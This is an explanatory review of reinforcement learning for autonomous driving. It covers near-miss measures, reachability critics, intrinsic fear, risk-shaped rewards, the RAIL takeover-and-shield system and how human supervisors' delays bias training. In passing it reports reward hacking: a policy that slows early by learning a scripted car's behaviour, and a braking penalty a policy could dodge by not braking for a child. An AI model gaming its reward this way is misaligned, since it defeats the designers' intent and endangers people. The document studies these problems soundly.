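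The severity of a near miss may also matter. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* suggests that severe near-crashes may resemble crashes most closely, but notes that severity is hard to rate when there is no impact to measure. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 by hand. It concludes that near-crashes are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but that more work is needed to establish their validity for extreme crashes, which designers most want to prevent.

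All this evidence concerns human drivers, and a measure that predicts crashes well can still make a bad reward. Hard braking identifies dangerous roads because drivers brake hard to escape danger. But a policy penalized for hard braking can avoid the penalty by not braking for a child. TTC is safer in this respect because braking raises it.

### States from which no action helps

A car approaching a stationary truck at 20 m/s from 24 metres away has a time to collision (TTC) of 1.2 seconds, and so does a car approaching at 10 m/s from 12 metres away. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the slower car stops with 5.75 metres to spare. The faster one needs 25 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a crash.

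Reachability analysis captures this difference by identifying the states from which no available action avoids a collision. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, give each state x a score h(x), which is negative when the car is clear of the obstacle and positive in a collision. The value of a state is the score at the worst moment of the best possible drive from there:

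V(x) = min over actions [max over time h(xₜ)]

If V is negative, some course of action avoids the collision. Suppose h is the negative of the gap in metres and the cars can only brake. V is then −5.75 for the slower car and no longer negative for the faster one.

A critic can learn these values from stored transitions, using the target

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(x′)}

where u is the action, x′ is the next state and V(x′) is the lowest Q available there. An ordinary critic adds up rewards, so a long stretch of good driving can outweigh one terrible moment. This critic carries the worst moment back to earlier states. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, which they expanded by data augmentation to 31 million samples. About 35% of the samples came from episodes that ended in a collision.

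They then used V to train a program that shares the steering with a human. Its penalty grows exponentially as V rises towards zero:

penalty = k exp[(V(x) − V₀) / d₀]

For example, if d₀ is 2, the penalty becomes about 20 times as large when V rises from −10 to −4, so the program gets a strong signal while it can still escape.

In simulation with a driver who responded weakly to the obstacle, the system avoided a collision in 93.4% of cases, compared with 89.2% for a method that used a risk field around the obstacle and 83.7% for plain soft actor-critic. With a more responsive driver, all three reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues say all three used identical reward functions, so the gain may have come from giving the program V as an input and from their constraint against entering the inescapable states, rather than from the growing penalty. They call this constraint hard, but they enforce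 it in training with a large penalty, which doesn't guarantee that the program will satisfy it.

They also tested their system in a real car at 12.5 m/s. In the most urgent tests, with two drivers, a comparison system scraped the obstacle once and theirs never did. Two drivers are too few to show a difference in collision rates.

### Agents that forget their catastrophes

A critic can also learn the chance that a state will lead to failure. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) developed such a predictor in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* to stop agents from forgetting catastrophes. Like the Pong program that forgot its penalty, an agent that avoids a catastrophe gets hardly any new examples of it, and the old ones drop out of the replay buffer or become a tiny share of it. The network's estimates for those states then drift until the agent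 enters them again. They write that a self-driving car with this flaw would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to.

They demonstrated this with a toy game. A player on a hill earns more the higher she stands, but dies if she walks off the top. A deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent that Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari, soon learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it ended up always walking towards it.

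Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network F(s) to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the k preceding states in a danger buffer, which it never empties, and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. F trains on equal numbers from each. The critic's target then becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

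where the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The danger buffer thus keeps influencing the critic long after the catastrophes have stopped.

In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also increased the score in all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as without it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have scored more by risking death than by avoiding it.

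They also tested replay weighting directly, by replaying catastrophic states more often without the fear network, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN, though they give no figures for this test. They conclude that the agent needs a penalty across a zone of danger around the catastrophe.

The zone has to be wide enough to begin while failure can still be avoided. In a pole-balancing task, a five-step zone failed in some runs because the pole was already bound to fall when it entered the zone. With a 20-step zone, the agents did far better than the DQN. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, which is 25 steps at ten steps a second, so a five-step zone would be of little use.

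Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most λε, where λ scales the penalty and ε is the probability that the best policy is in the zone. If λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. In driving, the best policy may enter the zone often, because even a perfect driver passes within a metre or two of oncoming traffic every day.

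Equal sampling also inflates the predictions. If danger states make up 1% of all states, drawing danger and safe states equally often multiplies the odds of danger by 99. A well-trained F would then score a state with a true risk of 1% at about 50%. The score still ranks states correctly, but the designer would have to correct it before reading it as a probability.

F also differs from the reachability value V in that F describes what happened under the policies that produced the data, while V describes what the best possible action could achieve. Early in training, a poor policy may crash from states that a better one could handle, and these states stay in the danger buffer permanently.

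### When a small change calls for a different action

Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* that, close to an accident, a small change in the situation can require a completely different action. For example, a car may be able to turn left safely in front of an oncoming vehicle, but have to wait if that vehicle is slightly faster. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, so a network may average "go" and "wait" and make the car creep into the junction.

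Their system first trained two policies by imitation, one aggressive and one timid. It then used reinforcement learning to train a third policy to switch between them, with a small penalty for each step and a very large one for a collision. They designed five dangerous scenes, such as a lead car that stops abruptly or a truck that hides oncoming traffic. About half of the episodes used the dangerous version of a scene and the rest used a harmless one, which made danger common in training without any change to the replay.

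In CARLA, the switching policy collided less often than plain imitation and about as often as the timid policy, but reached its destination sooner than either. In a survey, 49 people preferred its driving in a merging scene. But in a simpler simulator, the policy slowed down before an oncoming car swerved off the road, which Cao and colleagues call reward hacking. The policy had presumably learned the scripted car's behavior, which would not help with real drivers.

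### Penalties that grow with risk

The designer can also include a near-miss measure directly in the reward. Suppose the policy loses 3 − TTC points on every step where TTC is below three seconds. In the truck scene, the penalty starts within a tenth of a second and reaches 2 points just before the truck leaves. The critic therefore gets a signal on each of 20 steps, even though there is no crash.

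Over the two seconds, these penalties add up to 21 points before discounting. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points, the penalties for five such close calls add up to more than that. If the car made 20 decisions a second, the total for each close call would roughly double. The designer therefore has to choose the penalty's scale together with the step rate. A penalty that is too large can make the policy overcautious.

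Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use a predicted risk instead of a measured one. Their system, GTR2L, trains several networks to predict what the surrounding traffic will do next. It combines the predicted cost ĉ of collisions and red-light violations with the uncertainty of the prediction σ̂:

f = 0.9ĉ + 0.1σ̂

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty includes the randomness of traffic and the disagreement between the networks. When uncertainty is high, the system predicts fewer steps ahead so that errors don't build up.

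The actor maximises Q − λf. During training, λ rises when the average risk is above 0.5 and falls when it is below. A brief danger may barely change this average. If 99 steps have a risk of 0.01 and one has a risk of 1, the average is about 0.02, so by this rule both λ and the penalty on the dangerous step fall towards zero. GTR2L also gives the critic a large penalty for unsafe outcomes, which doesn't depend on this average.

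The table shows test results in per cent for two signalised junctions in dense traffic and for a long route that ended on a motorway. FNI-RL is an earlier method inspired by fear in the brain.

| Method | Junctions: success | Junctions: collisions | Long route: success | Long route: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 93 | 3 | 46 | 32 |
| Soft actor-critic | 74 | 26 | 72 | 24 |
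| Soft actor-critic with safety constraint | 79 | 21 | 81 | 17 |
| FNI-RL | 90 | 9 | 88 | 12 |
| GTR2L | 96 | 3 | 95 | 5 |

GTR2L did best overall, although the simple rule-based driver had as few collisions at the junctions. Hu and colleagues tested GTR2L only in simulation. On the long route, its collision rate near the end of training rose from 6% to about 11% when they removed the reasoning about other drivers, and to 9.5% when they removed the adjustable safety margin around other vehicles. They didn't remove the risk penalty, so its contribution is unknown. The second and third rows of the table come closer to isolating a penalty, but that constraint uses actual violations, not near misses.

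### What the threshold selects

To replay near misses more often, the system needs a rule for which steps count as near misses. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers use different indicators and thresholds, so the same driving data can give different numbers of near-crashes. One rule it lists requires braking of 1.5 m/s² together with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². Another requires a headway of less than 0.6 seconds, where headway is the time the car needs to cover the gap ahead. The truck scene is a near miss under the headway rule, because the headway falls to 0.5 seconds, but not under the braking rule, because the car never brakes.

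Suppose the buffer holds 30,000 steps, of which 60 have a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds, 600 have one below 3 seconds and 3,000 have one below 5 seconds. The designer reserves 32 of the 128 samples in each batch for near misses. Over 30,000 batches, a 1.5-second threshold means replaying each selected step an average of 16,000 times, which risks overfitting. A 5-second threshold reduces that to 320 times, but most of the selected steps may come from ordinary traffic queues.

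A sharp threshold also magnifies sensor errors. If the measured gap of 30 metres is off by up to one metre and the closing speed of 10 m/s by up to 1 m/s, the true TTC could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.4 seconds. With a threshold of three seconds, that error alone can change whether a step counts as a near miss.

A continuous priority avoids the sharp cut-off:

p = |δ| + ε + cρ

Here ρ is a risk score between 0 and 1, and c sets its influence. The score can come from one measure or combine several, as in the driving system RAIL. With a TD error of 0.5, c = 2 and α = 0.6, the algorithm draws a step with a risk of 1 about 2.6 times as often as a step with no risk. It draws a step with a risk of 0.1 about 1.2 times as often as a step with no risk.

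But giving a near miss a higher priority doesn't lower its reward. In the truck scene, the car receives its usual +1 on every step and never crashes. If the algorithm replays those steps more often without changing the reward, the critic learns more thoroughly that holding speed behind the truck was harmless. The designer also needs a risk penalty, a failure predictor or enough examples in which the same behaviour ended in a crash.

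A penalty lowers the critic's value for holding speed, but the policy still has to find a better action. The actor moves towards whichever alternative the critic now rates highest, which might be braking or a swerve into the next lane that doesn't appear in the critic's training data. In a simulator, the policy can try the swerve and learn from the result, but it can't do this with a fixed log from real roads. A single takeover at the same gap would have added the driver's braking to the replay buffer.

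## What happens when takeovers and near misses are combined in one system?

A near miss shows how close the car came to a crash, and a takeover shows how to avoid one, so a designer may want the policy to learn from both. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL, a driving system that learns from both. At every step, RAIL calculates a single risk score and uses it to correct the policy's action before the car carries it out, to decide which transitions to replay, and to adjust the reward. A human can still take over at any time.

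RAIL is also a defence against hackers. Two of the three cues in its risk score are used to detect tampering with the car's controls or sensors.

### From three cues to one score

The first cue compares the curvature of the planned path with that of the path the car drove. A steering fault or a false steering command makes the two differ.

The second cue converts time to collision (TTC) into a number between 0 and 1:

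r = exp(−TTC / τ)

The constant τ sets the time scale, but Wasif and colleagues don't give its value. If τ were two seconds, the cue would be 0.22 at a TTC of three seconds and 0.61 at one second.

The third cue measures how unusual the lidar readings are. The simulated lidar measures the distance to the nearest object in 72 directions. RAIL compares these distances with clean data and accounts for which ones normally vary together, so a phantom obstacle can raise the cue even if each distance is plausible by itself.

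RAIL combines the cues with a formula known as a noisy-OR:

risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

If the cues were independent and each product wr were the probability that its cue had detected a real danger, the score would be the probability that at least one cue had. The weights are 0.3 for path tracking, 0.4 for TTC and 0.3 for lidar. RAIL starts to correct the policy's action when the score exceeds 0.3.

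| Cues at their maximum of 1, others at 0 | Risk score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.706 | Yes |
| TTC only | 0.4 | Yes |
| Path tracking only | 0.3 | No |
| Lidar only | 0.3 | No |

Path tracking or lidar alone gives at most 0.3, so neither could trigger a correction without some support from another cue. Wasif and colleagues argue that the noisy-OR avoids the underestimates that come from adding the cues. But with the same weights, a weighted sum is never lower than the noisy-OR. When all three cues are at 1, the sum is 1 and the noisy-OR is 0.706.

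The formula for the path-tracking cue has a more serious problem. It applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), to the size of the mismatch. The mismatch can't be negative, and the logistic function of zero is 0.5, so the cue can't fall below 0.5. Yet Wasif and colleagues describe it as close to zero when the car follows its path well. With this formula, even perfect driving would have a risk score of at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. One test variant that used all three cues had an average risk score of 0.12, so the program probably used a different formula.

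The difference would change when RAIL acts. Suppose τ is two seconds, the lidar cue is zero and the car is following its path perfectly. The score then passes 0.3 when TTC falls below 1.64 seconds if the path-tracking cue is 0.5, as in the printed formula, but only below 0.58 seconds if the cue is zero. In the earlier truck scene, where TTC falls to one second, RAIL would step in about 16 metres behind the truck with a cue of 0.5 and would do nothing with a cue of zero.

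### Correcting the action

When the score exceeds the threshold, RAIL blends the policy's action a with a safer action ã:

u = (1 − m)a + mã

Here u is the action the car executes and m is the safer action's share of control. If the policy sets the pedals to +0.2 (light acceleration), the safer action is −0.8 (firm braking), and m is 0.5, the car brakes at −0.3. The share m rises with the risk, but Wasif and colleagues don't give the function that relates the two.

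RAIL smooths the risk score over time and limits how fast m can change. This prevents jerky driving but delays the response to a sudden hazard. Suppose each new reading counts for a fifth of the smoothed score, and the raw score jumps from 0.1 to 0.4. The smoothed score takes five steps to pass 0.3. At ten steps a second, that is half a second, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres.

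Blending two actions can also produce one that is worse than either. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the safer action would pass it on the right, their average steers the car straight at it.

The safer action comes from one of several simple rules, called shields, such as a speed limit or a bias towards braking. A contextual bandit chooses among them. This learning method picks an option to suit the current situation and learns only from the result of that option. Each shield has a score that depends on the three cues, and a higher score makes it more likely to be picked. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three shields probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Wasif and colleagues reduce this randomness as training continues.

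After using a shield, the bandit receives feedback of 1 if no takeover follows within a set time and 0 if one does, minus a small penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The shield gets full credit even if the danger would have passed without it. A failure brings only the small penalty, so a poor shield that the bandit often picks could gain more from harmless situations than it loses from dangerous ones.

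### What the policy learns from

RAIL trains the policy with soft actor-critic. Each stored transition contains the action the car executed, which may be the policy's own, a blend or the human's. When the policy's action is corrected, the critic therefore learns only what followed the corrected action. RAIL also labels each transition with the policy's original proposal, the shield's proposal, the risk score and a takeover flag.

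The replay priority combines the TD error, the risk score and the takeover flag. Wasif and colleagues say that in practice takeover steps get the highest priority, followed by high-risk near misses. Low-risk steps keep a small priority so that the policy continues to train on ordinary driving. Importance weights offset the uneven sampling.

They print no formula for the priority. One that would fit their description is

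p = |δ| + ε + cρ + hT

where ρ is the risk score, T is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and c and h set the size of the two bonuses. Suppose c = 2, h = 3, the prioritisation exponent is 0.6 and every step has a TD error of 0.5.

| Step | Risk score | Priority | Draws relative to an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Takeover | 0.4 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

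Adding the terms wouldn't guarantee the intended order, because an ordinary step with a TD error of 10 would have a higher priority than any of these. To always keep takeovers first, the designer would have to cap the TD errors or reserve a share of each batch for takeovers.

If the importance weights fully correct for the ranking, the ranking only changes how quickly the critic learns. Wasif and colleagues don't say how strong their correction is or whether it applies to the actor.

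RAIL subtracts penalties for safety violations and takeovers from the ordinary task reward, and adds a term that favours low risk even when nothing goes wrong. This term lowers the reward for near misses, which replay alone doesn't do. Again, the formula and the sizes of the penalties are missing.

The designer could write the low-risk term as a penalty that subtracts the risk score at each step, or as a bonus that adds 1 minus the score. The two versions differ by exactly 1 per step, so the choice matters only when drives vary in length. Suppose a route takes 400 steps at normal speed and 800 at half speed, with an average risk of 0.15 either way. Ignoring discounting, the bonus adds 340 points at normal speed and 680 at half speed, so it rewards driving slowly. The penalty subtracts 60 points at normal speed and 120 at half speed, so it favors driving faster or even ending the drive early,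 which a collision does in RAIL's simulator.

Using one score for all three purposes also means that any error in it affects all three. If a phantom obstacle raises the score during training, the shield brakes, the reward falls and the algorithm replays the event more often. The policy may then learn to brake on an empty road.

### Results in two simulators

In MetaDrive, Wasif and colleagues compared RAIL with HACO and HAIM-DRL, two earlier methods that learn from takeovers without a task reward. They trained each method for 30,000 steps. The table gives means and standard deviations, which they say come from five training runs. The disturbance rate is the share of steps on which the car accelerated beyond a comfort limit.

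| Measure | HACO | HAIM-DRL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return per test drive | 350.01 ± 9.72 | 354.34 ± 11.08 | 360.65 ± 23.06 |
| Success rate | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| Violations per test drive | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| Disturbance rate | 0.038 ± 0.0083 | 0.0023 ± 0.00072 | 0.0027 ± 0.00052 |
| Violations during training | 30.05 ± 10.89 | 29.84 ± 10.25 | 29.07 ± 11.36 |

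RAIL and HAIM-DRL had practically the same return. RAIL's was 6.3 points higher, but with five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 11.4. Soft actor-critic without human help had a higher return than either, 384.56 ± 37.5, but needed a million steps.

The comparison may also not have been fair. Wasif and colleagues say that all the methods used the same observation encoder, random seeds and training budget. But their MetaDrive results for CPO, a standard safe-learning algorithm, match to the last digit those that Li and colleagues published with HACO in 2022. Nearly all the other baseline figures, including those for HACO and HAIM-DRL in the table, match the ones published with HAIM-DRL in 2024. New training runs are unlikely to reproduce so many digits, so the figures probably come from the earlier papers.

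If so, the set-ups differed. Li and colleagues gave their car 240 lidar-like distances, compared with RAIL's 72, and counted only collisions as violations, whereas Wasif and colleagues also count lane departures. The figures of 0.75 and 0.76 violations per drive may therefore measure different things.

RAIL's shields also seem to have been active during testing, because the test results include average risk scores and the effect of changing how RAIL picks shields, whereas Li and colleagues tested HACO's policy without a guardian. If a shield prevents a poor policy from failing, the success rate rises even if the policy has learned nothing from takeovers or near misses.

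In CARLA, after 8,000 training steps, RAIL had a success rate of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for HAIM-DRL and 0.35 for HACO. It also had more violations per drive, with 12.38 compared with 11.25 for HAIM-DRL and 12.14 for HACO. Wasif and colleagues don't report the spread of these results or the number of test drives. With 100 drives for each method, the standard error of the difference between 0.41 and 0.38 would be about 0.07, even without counting variation between training runs.

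When simulated attackers added false steering or acceleration commands, RAIL succeeded in 68% of drives and HAIM-DRL in 62%. With RAIL, 34% of attacked drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 65% with HAIM-DRL. When the attack added phantom obstacles to the lidar data, RAIL succeeded in 80% of drives and HAIM-DRL in 77%, and the share of attacked drives that ended in a crash or off the road was 11% with RAIL and 20% with HAIM-DRL.

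### The part nobody removed

To find out which components mattered, Wasif and colleagues removed or simplified them one at a time.

| Change to RAIL | Success rate | Violations per drive | Disturbance rate | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 22.8 |
| No path-tracking cue | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0140 | 22.7 |
| No TTC cue | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.0220 | 22.5 |
| No lidar cue | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.0049 | 23.3 |
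| Fixed shields instead of the bandit | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 19.7 |
| Equal cue weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.0056 | 20.4 |
| No shield penalty | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 16.6 |

None of these tests replaces prioritised replay with uniform replay. They also don't remove the takeover penalty or the low-risk reward, unless the "shield penalty" is part of the reward. That penalty is more likely to be a small deduction from the bandit's feedback. Without it, RAIL overused its shields and the car drove more slowly. Violations fell slightly, but so did the success rate.

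Removing the TTC cue reduced success the most, from 0.85 to 0.67. This drop is more than twice the spread between runs of the full system, so it is probably real, although the ablation results don't include spreads. The smaller drops, to 0.83 and 0.81, could be due to chance.

Even the TTC result doesn't show that replaying near misses helps. The TTC cue feeds into the risk score, which controls the shields, the replay and the reward. Without the cue, RAIL would brake less often for obstacles, replay fewer near misses and give less reward for keeping a distance, and the change in the shields alone could account for the whole drop.

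The results suggest that, in a simulator, a system combining takeovers, near misses and shields can reach about the same success rate as HAIM-DRL with the same number of training steps, and that TTC is an important part of that system. They don't show whether the replay ranking helps. There is no sign of a large benefit, since HAIM-DRL reached about the same success rate without any risk-based priority, but the many other differences between the two systems could be masking one.

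A later version appeared in August 2026 at a vehicle security conference. In the abstract of *RAIL*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) rename the score the Intrusion Risk Index and again say that takeovers and near misses guide learning through the replay and the rewards. They report that RAIL cuts the attack success rate by up to 48%, which agrees with the January figures (from 65% to 34%). They also say that RAIL matches expert-level success, although in the January results the human expert completed every drive and RAIL completed 85%.

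### An experiment that would isolate the replay

The simplest useful test would change only the replay rule and keep the shields, the takeover penalty and the risk score the same. But the effect of replay may depend on the reward, so the experiment should include each replay rule with and without the low-risk term.

| Replay rule | Low-risk term in reward | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
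| Uniform | No | The starting point for comparison |
| Uniform | Yes | The effect of the reward alone |
| Risk-ranked | No | The effect of the ranking alone |
| Risk-ranked | Yes | Whether the ranking adds to the reward |
| Same bonuses, assigned to random steps | Yes | Whether it matters which steps get the extra replay |

The last version would use the same priority bonuses as the risk-ranked one but shuffle them among the stored steps. If it did as well as the risk-ranked version, the benefit would come from uneven sampling in general, not from replaying dangerous steps more often.

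Different policies would cause different takeovers, which would give each version different training data. The researchers could avoid this by first training all five versions on the same recorded buffer. They would then repeat the experiment with each policy learning while it drove, under a scripted supervisor that always followed the same takeover rule. The first stage would isolate the effect of the replay rule, and the second would show whether that effect lasts when each policy's driving affects its training data.

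In both stages, the researchers should test the finished policies with the shields switched off and no supervisor. Testing again with the shields on would show how much of any difference remains in the complete system. Each test would need ordinary routes as well as dangerous scenes.

The experiment should also vary how rare takeovers are. In Li and colleagues' training of HACO, the human drove about 28% of the steps. Wasif and colleagues don't say who the human was in RAIL's training or how many steps they drove. If the share was similar, RAIL's batch of 1,024 transitions, drawn uniformly, would already contain about 284 takeover steps, so takeovers would be well represented without extra weighting. Drawing them three times as often as ordinary steps would raise the number to about 545, more than half of the batch.

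A better test would compare buffers in which takeover steps make up 28%, 1% and 0.1% of the data. If prioritised replay helps by countering dilution, its advantage should grow as takeovers become rarer. At 0.1%, a buffer of 30,000 steps would hold only 30 takeover steps, perhaps from a single event, so this condition would need a much larger buffer. A buffer of a million steps would hold 1,000 takeover steps from about 30 events.

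Five training runs per version would be too few. RAIL's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 31 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. With five runs of each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more. At HACO's 50 minutes of human supervision per run, 31 runs of all five versions would take about 130 hours for each share of takeovers. A scripted supervisor would make this many runs practical.

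## What if the human is late, wrong or inconsistent?

Unlike a scripted supervisor, which follows the same rule on every drive, a person reacts late, misses some dangers, sometimes takes over when nothing is wrong, and gets tired. A learner that gives takeovers top priority replays these errors more often, along with the useful corrections.

### The mistake comes before the takeover

In the earlier truck scene, the car travels at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a truck travelling at 10 m/s. The policy should start braking but holds the car's speed. Suppose the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the pedal. At ten steps a second, the buffer gains 15 transitions that contain the mistake, with nothing to mark it as one.

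| Time before takeover onset | Gap | Braking needed | Entry in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 1.7 m/s² | Policy's driving, reward +1 |
| 1.0 s | 25 m | 2.0 m/s² | Policy's driving, reward +1 |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | Policy's driving, reward +1 |
| 0 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² | Takeover |

If the human then drives for three seconds, the event consists of 15 mistaken steps and 30 takeover steps. Under uniform sampling, a third of the draws from this event are mistaken steps. If the algorithm draws each takeover step 9.3 times as often as each mistaken step, as PHIL does at an advantage of +3, that share falls to 5%. With a factor of 99, as in the equal-share rule, it falls to 0.5%. A policy that copies the human therefore learns to brake firmly at 15 metres but not to brake gently at 30 metres.

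A critic can partly correct for a late takeover, because it carries values back to earlier steps. With PHIL's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of −10 at takeover onset shrinks to −4.6 at the step where the mistake began, or to −2.1 if the supervisor took three seconds to take over. But once the policy has learned to brake at 15 metres by itself, the penalty stops, and the reward doesn't favour braking earlier unless it also penalises short gaps or hard braking.

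### How long do drivers take?

Most studies of takeover time measure it from the moment the car asks the driver to take control, but they use different end points. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), for example, defines reaction time as the time until the driver's first steering or braking input, and takeover time as the time until the steering wheel has turned by two degrees.

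*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. It also cites 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with another task.

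These figures are only a rough guide to a supervisor's delay, because the supervisor of a learning policy gets no takeover request and has to notice the mistake first. The same is true of many takeovers in cars with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted. A takeover flag can come after the driver's first action as well as after the policy's mistake.

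The spread in reaction times makes a fixed correction unreliable. Suppose the designer marks the last 15 steps before every takeover as mistaken. This wrongly marks seven good steps if the driver reacted in 0.8 seconds, and leaves 16 mistaken steps counted as good driving if the driver took 3.1 seconds.

### Needless takeovers, missed dangers and tired supervisors

When a supervisor takes over needlessly, the learner penalises a sound action. Suppose a method labels a blocked action −1, as proxy value propagation does, and the critic's target for a safe merge is +0.9 when the supervisor leaves the car alone. If a nervous supervisor interrupts one such merge in ten, the average target is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71. If the algorithm also replays each interrupted merge ten times as often and doesn't correct for this, the average falls to (0.81 − 1) / 1.9 = −0.10, and the critic learns a negative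 value for safe merges.

A near-miss measure can help identify false alarms. A takeover on an open road with no object nearby is doubtful, and the designer could give it a lower priority. But the supervisor may have seen a hazard that the sensors missed, so low measured risk isn't enough reason to discard the takeover.

When the supervisor fails to take over when they should, the car can learn that a dangerous action is acceptable, especially under a method like Expert Intervention Learning, which treats the lack of a takeover as approval. If the supervisor misses close passes of cyclists at random, the close passes that did prompt a takeover can outweigh the missed ones, and replaying takeovers more often helps. But if the supervisor never sees cyclists on the far side of the car, the buffer contains no takeovers for close passes on that side, so the designer needs to add a separate penalty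 for passing too close.

Supervisors also differ. Suppose one person takes over when time to collision falls to three seconds and another waits until 1.5. At two seconds, the first person has already rejected the policy's action and the second still accepts it. The critic's input doesn't identify the supervisor, so the critic learns an average that matches neither. Averaging their steering carries the same danger as RAIL's blending of two actions, because the two people may steer around different sides of an obstacle.

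The same person also varies from moment to moment. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, recorded 41 drivers in a full-size simulator as they took over at 100 km/h to avoid roadworks. They modelled each driver with three limitations: errors in judging distance, sensitivity to fast-approaching objects, and a delay of up to two seconds between decision and action. A version that updated these limitations during the takeover predicted hazardous takeovers earlier than versions that held them fixed. The first seconds of a correction may therefore be the least suitable to copy. All the drivers were between 20 and 35 and came from one university, so drivers in general probably vary more.

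Fatigue changes these faults over the course of training. As the policy improves, the supervisor watches for longer between takeovers, and attention may lapse. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation had faster initial reactions, such as looking back at the road. If awareness declines during a session, the takeovers near the end will tend to be the most delayed, and those correct the mistakes that matter most, the ones the improved policy still makes.

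### Forty people in a driving simulator

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the supervisor's skill and attention matter, with 40 participants aged 21 to 34. Their method, Hug-DRL, is closely related to PHIL, which has the same lead authors. The policy controlled only the steering and had to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing.

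Hug-DRL trains the actor to copy human actions, but only those that the critic rates above the policy's own choice. The preprint, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, gives the weight of the copying term as

ω = λᵏ × {max[exp(Q(s, aᴴ) − Q(s, π(s))), 1] − 1}

where k counts the drives so far and λ is slightly below 1. An advantage of zero or less gives a weight of 0, so the actor ignores the correction. An advantage of 1 gives 1.72 at the start of training, and 0.23 after 200 drives if λ is 0.99. The formula protects the actor from clumsy guidance as long as the critic can recognise it, which is the same condition that PHIL's priority rule depends on.

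A takeover began when the participant turned the wheel by more than five degrees, and ended when the wheel had not moved for 0.2 seconds. The buffer therefore lacks the first part of each correction. A driver who held the wheel steady during a long swerve would also have given control back to the policy.

Ten licensed drivers practised for 30 minutes and then guided Hug-DRL and two simpler methods, without knowing which was which. The simpler methods were IA-RL, which copies every human action with a fixed weight, and HI-RL, which uses human actions only to train the critic. Each training session lasted 500 drives. Drives under Hug-DRL lasted 93 steps on average, compared with 83 for IA-RL, 76 for HI-RL and 44 for TD3 with no human help.

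Wu and colleagues tested the effect of attention by comparing two ways of supervising Hug-DRL. In intermittent guidance, participants could step in during 30 of every 100 drives, and their screens were off for the rest. In continuous guidance, they watched every drive. People drove 14.9% of the steps in the intermittent sessions and 25.0% in the continuous ones. Rewards rose sooner with continuous guidance but ended at about the same level, and participants rated intermittent guidance as less work. This suggests that supervisors can take long breaks with little effect on the final reward. However, the same ten people did the intermittent sessions first and then practised for another 30 minutes before the continuous ones, so practice may have affected the comparison.

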